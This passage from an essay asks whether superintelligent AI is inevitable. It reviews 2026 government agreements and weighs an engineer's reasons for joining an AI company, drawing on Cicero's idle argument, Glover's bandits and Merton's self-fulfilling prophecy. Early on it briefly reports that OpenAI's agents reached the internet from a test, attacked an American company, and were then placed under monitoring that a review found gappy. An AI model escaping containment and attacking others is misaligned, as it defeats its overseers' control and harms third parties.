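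Anthropic tries to stay in front so that others will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", but he acknowledges that this also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that competitors copy the racing along with the practices, and that Anthropic's practices are not good enough to make up for this. In the simplest version of Armstrong's model, with *μ* = 1 and the highest enmity, a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 75 to 80 per cent. But every team in that version is equally careful, and the model does not include a team that leads others to take more care. Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about whether Anthropic has done so.

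### What governments agreed

President Trump refused to slow AI development. CBS News reported him saying in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and after his November visit to China he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for all AI. But Frudd also reports that he was open to "reasonable" regulation if it did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

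On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court. Companies that had already decided to admit evaluators gave up little by signing. The accord may put some pressure on the others, because journalists and employees can notice a broken promise more easily than the absence of one.

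A few days earlier, the United States and China had announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements, neither of which limits what either country may build. The channel could still be useful. If an American agent escaped and accidentally attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked an American one, Beijing could quickly find out that nobody had ordered the attack. But neither country can use the channel to confirm that the other is restraining itself.

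Trump and Xi Jinping went somewhat further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. People who take part in a decision may also have little influence on it, for example if an officer has only ten seconds to approve a strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

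Bessent said that the understanding would not affect the race and that America must continue to lead it. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip limits three days before the meeting. In effect, the two governments agreed about one use of AI and kept competing to develop it. Countries have often done the same with weapons, since each can accept a rule about use without falling behind in development.

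Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than people. Wang wanted researchers to leave what he called the "default path", which would not necessarily mean stopping development.

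### What nobody has tried

The choices made in 2026 had their largest effect on how companies build AI. In July, OpenAI's agents could reach the open internet from a test. By October, OpenAI was training its most capable models without internet access and paying for constant monitoring, and two rival companies had agreed to let outsiders watch them work. People made these changes because an accident had made the danger vivid, and nothing about the technology required them. The METR and Redwood review shows that the new safeguards have gaps, so deciding to build agents more safely does not mean that companies have succeeded in doing so.

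Companies and governments have also shown that they can change dates, but so far only by days or weeks. The longest delays affected particular products, and OpenAI's pauses ended once it had made repairs it needed anyway. A stricter test would be whether a company continued a pause after fixing the immediate fault, while a competitor was gaining customers. The published record doesn't show whether the pauses delayed superintelligence at all, because that depends on what the other companies had ready.

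The events of 2026 provide hardly any evidence about whether superintelligent agents will ever arise. A determinist can point out that even the people most worried about AI kept building it, and that Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible. But the governments with the most power over development chose to compete rather than try to stop it. Trump's refusal was a decision, and a president with other views could make a different one. That president might then find that competition with China left no real alternative, as Dafoe's account would suggest, or that China was just as willing to slow down. China has rejected a slowdown that would have kept it behind, but nobody has yet offered it equal limits with inspectors on both sides.

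## What a person should do if it would happen anyway

An engineer with a job offer from an AI company may reason, much as the governments did in 2026, that highly intelligent agents are coming whether or not she helps, so she might as well help, or at least stop worrying. Even if she is right, it is not obvious what she should feel, do or say about it.

### From inevitable to welcome

In the abstract of *The future of AI*, Sutton writes that if AI is the inevitable next big step, "it should be embraced" with pride.

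Knowing that something is inevitable isn't enough to tell a person whether to welcome it. Some inevitable things, such as the end of winter, are pleasant, but many are unwelcome. Everybody dies, but few people welcome death. Large earthquakes will certainly strike Japan again, and the Japanese prepare for them without looking forward to them.

In *The inevitability fetish*, a blogger who writes as jodi7768 separates three claims that people tend to treat as one: that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should stop it, and that everyone should build and spread it as fast as possible. The first can be true when the other two are false, as with death. Nobody can prevent death forever, but most people try to postpone it, and only a monster would want to spread it.

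A patient with an incurable illness may be wise to give up hopeless treatments and spend her last months with her family. She can accept her death without approving of it. Similarly, someone who becomes convinced that superintelligent agents will arise eventually has a reason to stop trying to permanently prevent them, and to try instead to influence when they arise or what they are like.

Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is inevitable, and separately that it is desirable, because it could bring longer lives, an end to chronic pain and a greater capacity for joy. But if they can show that automation is good, they hardly need to show that it is inevitable. A cure for cancer would be worth finding sooner whether or not somebody was bound to find it eventually. Inevitability even reduces a person's responsibility for the result, since someone who brings an inevitable benefit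 or harm forward by a year is responsible for only one year of it.

The best defence of Sutton's advice is that fear could make the transition worse, which is also one of his reasons for distrusting central control. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes how this can happen among people. Police who expect violence from an unruly crowd may attack it, and the crowd then fights back, although it would have gone home if the police had waited. Attacking may still be rational for the police if they would lose much less by attacking a peaceful crowd than by letting a violent one get out of control. If AIs are like the crowd, treating them as enemies could make them hostile.

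The comparison works only if the agents would otherwise have been peaceful and respond to suspicion as people do. People in a crowd have ordinary human motives, but an AI's motives depend largely on its training, and treating it kindly would not remove a dangerous goal that it had learned in training. People can also be cautious without fear or pride, as a pilot can run through her checklist before take-off without treating the aeroplane as an enemy. If fear does make things worse, it does so whether or not AI is inevitable, so this defence supports Sutton's advice but not his reason for it.

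### The idle argument

Some people conclude from inevitability that effort is pointless. This is an ancient mistake, and Cicero, in *De Fato* (44 BC), gives an early account of it. Philosophers called it the *idle argument*, because anyone who accepted it would spend life doing nothing. It runs as follows:

1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
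2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument can be made without assuming fate, by starting from the idea that "you will recover" has always been either true or false.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, rejected the argument in the third century BC. He said that some outcomes are fated only together with the events that lead to them. Even if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he must still sleep with a woman to have him. Even if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. Likewise, a patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover. Rackham's translation of Cicero calls such events "condestinate".

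The error is in the first two steps. "You will recover" does not imply "you would recover whatever you did". Suppose calling a doctor raises the chance of recovery from 30 to 90 per cent. The idle argument divides patients into those who will recover and those who will not, and assumes that calling the doctor makes no difference within either group. But calling the doctor makes a patient much more likely to recover.

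Chrysippus did think that some outcomes are fixed whatever people do, and gave the date of Socrates' death as an example. An eclipse would have been a better example, because Socrates' death depended on a jury condemning him and on his refusing his friends' offer to help him escape. Superintelligence is more like Milo's wrestling match, because somebody has to build it.

The same reply applies to optimists. Someone may be right that highly intelligent agents will turn out well, but only because other people worry about them and work on making them safe. On 31 December 1999, many people expected few important computers to fail when the date changed, and they were right at least partly because programmers had spent years correcting the software. A programmer who had stopped work because of that forecast would have misunderstood it.

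Carneades, a sceptic of the following century, was not satisfied with Chrysippus' answer. He argued that if everything follows from earlier causes, then necessity produces everything and nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. According to Gellius' *Noctes Atticae*, however, Chrysippus defined fate as an unalterable chain of events and still held that people control their own plans and decisions. Philosophers still argue about this, but the patient can decide whether to call a doctor without settling it. Even without knowing what is fated, she knows that people who call doctors recover more often.

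Chrysippus leaves one difficulty for the engineer with the job offer. Milo needs an opponent, but not any particular one, so if one wrestler withdraws, another may take his place.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence". They thereby accept that people who join in can change the date, so their claim is weaker than "it makes no difference what I do", which the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It".

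In Glover's best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a plate of 100 baked beans. Each bandit takes one plate. The following week they feel guilty, so when they return, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). Together they have still taken every bean, and the villagers are just as hungry as they were the week before.

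Glover concluded that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person should count his share of the harm rather than zero. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, calls this the principle of divisibility. In one example, 100 bandits eat 10,000 beans between them, so each is responsible for 100 beans, or one lunch. Glover also described a "size illusion", in which people go from thinking "my donation won't end the famine" to thinking "my donation won't help anyone".

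The beans example is a good answer to an engineer who says that her share is too small to matter, because a tiny share of an enormous effect can still be large. Suppose she is one of 1,000 equally productive engineers who would together take ten years to build a superintelligent agent. Without her, the other 999 would take about 3.7 days longer. Around 170,000 people die in the world every day, so if the agent would prevent a tenth of those deaths, her work would save more than 60,000 lives. If the agent is dangerous, her work leaves people 3.7 fewer days to make it safer. All these figures except the death rate are invented.

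Glover's bandit example doesn't answer an engineer who says that someone else would take her place. If one bandit had stayed at home, the villagers would have kept 100 beans, unless a 101st bandit had been waiting to take his place. Glover discussed this excuse using a different case, a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that another scientist will take if the first one refuses. He was a consequentialist about such cases, so he thought that an act that really makes no difference is not wrong. But he also thought that people often overlook some of the differences they make.

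If an engineer refuses to work on an AI project, her replacement is rarely identical. If the company's second choice is 90 per cent as productive as she is, her refusal still delays the project by about nine hours. Her refusal also leaves the field one engineer short if the replacement comes from a rival AI company, but not if he would otherwise have designed bridges.

Glover also described what he called spirals, as when a political party that loses voters looks less worth voting for and so loses more. One resignation from an AI company might likewise encourage others, especially if the person is well known, and one famous recruit might attract ten more. If the race is close, a few such people can determine which company leads, though in most cases one engineer will not change the order.

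Glover worried that if everybody accepted his conclusion, people would commit terrible acts after persuading themselves, on poor evidence, that their acts made no difference. He discussed whether it would be better to keep the idea secret. An engineer choosing between a very large salary and a clear conscience is badly placed to estimate how easily the company could replace her, so she could ask someone who gains nothing from the answer.

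Some people think that refusing to take part can be right even when it changes nothing. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum describes a university official who defended an unpopular policy by asking what good a moral stand would have done. Weizenbaum answered that "the good of a moral act inheres in the act itself". A consequentialist will think this gives too much weight to avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing. But even a consequentialist might hesitate to take a job in a weapons laboratory that someone else would otherwise take, which suggests that people care about more than consequences.

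### The careful builder

A better version of the excuse is that if somebody is going to build superintelligent agents anyway, it had better be somebody careful. The weapons scientist says that he makes no difference, but the careful builder claims to improve the outcome, and she may be right. Suppose a careless company is certain to build a superintelligent agent, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and a careful company could build one with a 5 per cent chance. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance of disaster falls to 12.5 per cent.

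But joining a race can change how carefully everyone works. If the competition makes both companies hurry, so that their chances of disaster rise to 10 and 30 per cent, the overall chance is 20 per cent again, and the careful company has achieved nothing. If they hurry more than that, its joining has done harm. The calculation also leaves out every agent after the first. If the careless company finishes its own agent a year later, the careful one may only have postponed the danger, unless its agent or its example protects people from the second.

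Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that careful companies have improved the race by joining it. In *You Better Mechanize*, written when the company Mechanize launched, he argues more generally that whether speeding up AI makes sense depends mainly on how near superintelligence is. Mechanize's founders do not expect it until about 2045. If they are right, he accepts that automating ordinary jobs sooner could make sense, because people would enjoy the benefits for years before facing the greatest dangers. If it is near, he thinks their work leaves less time to prepare and makes a good outcome less likely. He reports that the founders told Patel, an investor in their company, in an interview that they were unsure whether speeding up AI makes good outcomes more or less likely. They thought people should perhaps care mainly about those alive today, some of whom will die if progress is slower.

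In another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies risks from AI, partly defended Mechanize. He wanted more effort to go into specialised AI and less into general superintelligence, and he saw automating labour as a step in that direction. This is also a displacement argument, but here a safer product displaces a more dangerous one. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that he had hardly ever heard a company pitch a *less* specialised product. Mechanize wanted to teach AIs to complete long tasks, coordinate with others and change their priorities when they met obstacles. Ngo's argument is stronger, because an agent with those skills could use them for almost any goal.

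An individual can also work carefully inside a careless company. She might notice a fault that her replacement would have missed, but most of her work may go into making the system more capable. Her influence depends partly on her willingness to leave, since managers can safely ignore the objections of someone who will never resign. She would do well to decide before she starts what would make her resign, and preferably to tell a friend. Otherwise she can excuse each new risk by saying that someone careless would replace her.

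### When the forecast helps itself

A person who says publicly that AI is inevitable may help to make it so. Critics of determinism got this idea, one of their best, from the sociologist Robert Merton, whose work on simultaneous discoveries also gave determinists some of their best evidence. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) imagines a sound bank in 1932. A false rumour spreads that the bank cannot pay its depositors, and they rush to withdraw their money. The rumour then comes true, because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. Merton also gave the example of two countries that believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms itself against the other, and the weapons make war more likely.

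Merton noted that self-fulfilling prophecies occur only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. He added that the false prophet will seem to have been right all along. When a rumour that a bank is insolvent makes it fail, people see the failure but not what would have happened without the rumour. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people act on it. Someone who warns of an AI disaster usually hopes that people will act on the warning and prevent the disaster.

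Recent critics think AI companies benefit from the first kind. According to jodi7768, technology leaders call AI inevitable because they need investors' money to build it, and AI would be less inevitable without that money. In The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, L. M. Sacasas finds it curious that people who are sure AI will triumph work so hard to impose it. His examples include Ohio State University, which has made the use of AI compulsory, and Purdue University, which requires "AI competency" for graduation. He also quotes Weizenbaum's description of inevitability as "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", which relieves those who believe in it of responsibility.

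A forecast that everybody will adopt AI can create its own evidence. If universities require students to use AI to graduate, the number of users will rise, and someone can cite the rise as proof that everybody is adopting it. But the rise is evidence about the spread of existing products. A student who would rather write her own essays has little effect on whether anyone builds a superintelligent agent.

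Biggs proposes a stricter test, under which a prophecy fulfilled itself only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Beliefs often follow the facts instead. For example, investors may expect AI to succeed because they have watched it improve and seen customers pay for it, in which case less confident talk would change little. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved fail to see that their own belief helped cause the outcome.

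Even Merton's bank example does badly on this test. Biggs reviews statistical studies of American banks before federal deposit insurance and finds that runs forced sound banks to stop paying out for a while, but there is little evidence that runs often caused solvent banks to fail. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's story, the banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than those that survived.

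In an experiment that Biggs describes, a song's quality and visitors' beliefs about its popularity both had a large effect on how often it was downloaded. Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts offered songs on a website and showed visitors how often others had downloaded each one. Partway through, they reversed the figures, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. Downloads of the worst songs rose and downloads of the best fell, but over time the very best songs climbed back up.

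Belief can also attract a lot of money to something that cannot work. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50 per cent profit in 45 days, supposedly from trading postal coupons. He paid early investors with later investors' money, and the sums quadrupled every month until the scheme collapsed. The investors' confidence made him look successful without making the coupons profitable. AI has had a similar disappointment, though without the fraud. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Governments funded much research in those years, but at the end of them machines still could not do much of the work that people do.

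Calling superintelligence inevitable could not make it feasible, but if it is feasible, the claim could plausibly bring it sooner by attracting money and engineers. No experiment has measured the size of this effect. Researchers could test part of it by giving engineers or investors the same technical evidence with and without the claim that AI is inevitable, and comparing what they choose to work on or fund. A short experiment would probably underestimate the effect of hearing the claim for years from people one admires.

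Talk may matter most when people are waiting to see what others do. In the earlier stag hunt, a laboratory should hold back only if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival will. If confident talk about an unstoppable race lowers its estimate from 70 to 60 per cent, it should start racing, and the talk will have helped cause the race it predicted. A fall from 40 to 30 per cent would change nothing, because the laboratory was already racing. Critics who insist that nothing is inevitable can have the opposite effect by making restraint look more likely, so their claim may also be partly self-fulfilling.

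Biggs compares Marxists, who concluded that the revolution was inevitable and that they should therefore help bring it about, with economists who think markets are natural and so ought to be created. He thinks such theories motivate people because they combine a forecast with an ideal. Mechanize's invitation to "accelerate the inevitable" also combines the two. An engineer who finds it exciting could ask whether she is responding to the forecast or the ideal.

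Mechanize's founders are recruiting, so they have an interest in being believed, but they may still be right. Their interest is a reason to check their claims rather than reject them, just as a sensible patient gets a second opinion when a surgeon earns money from the operations she recommends. It doesn't affect how well their examples of simultaneous invention support their argument.
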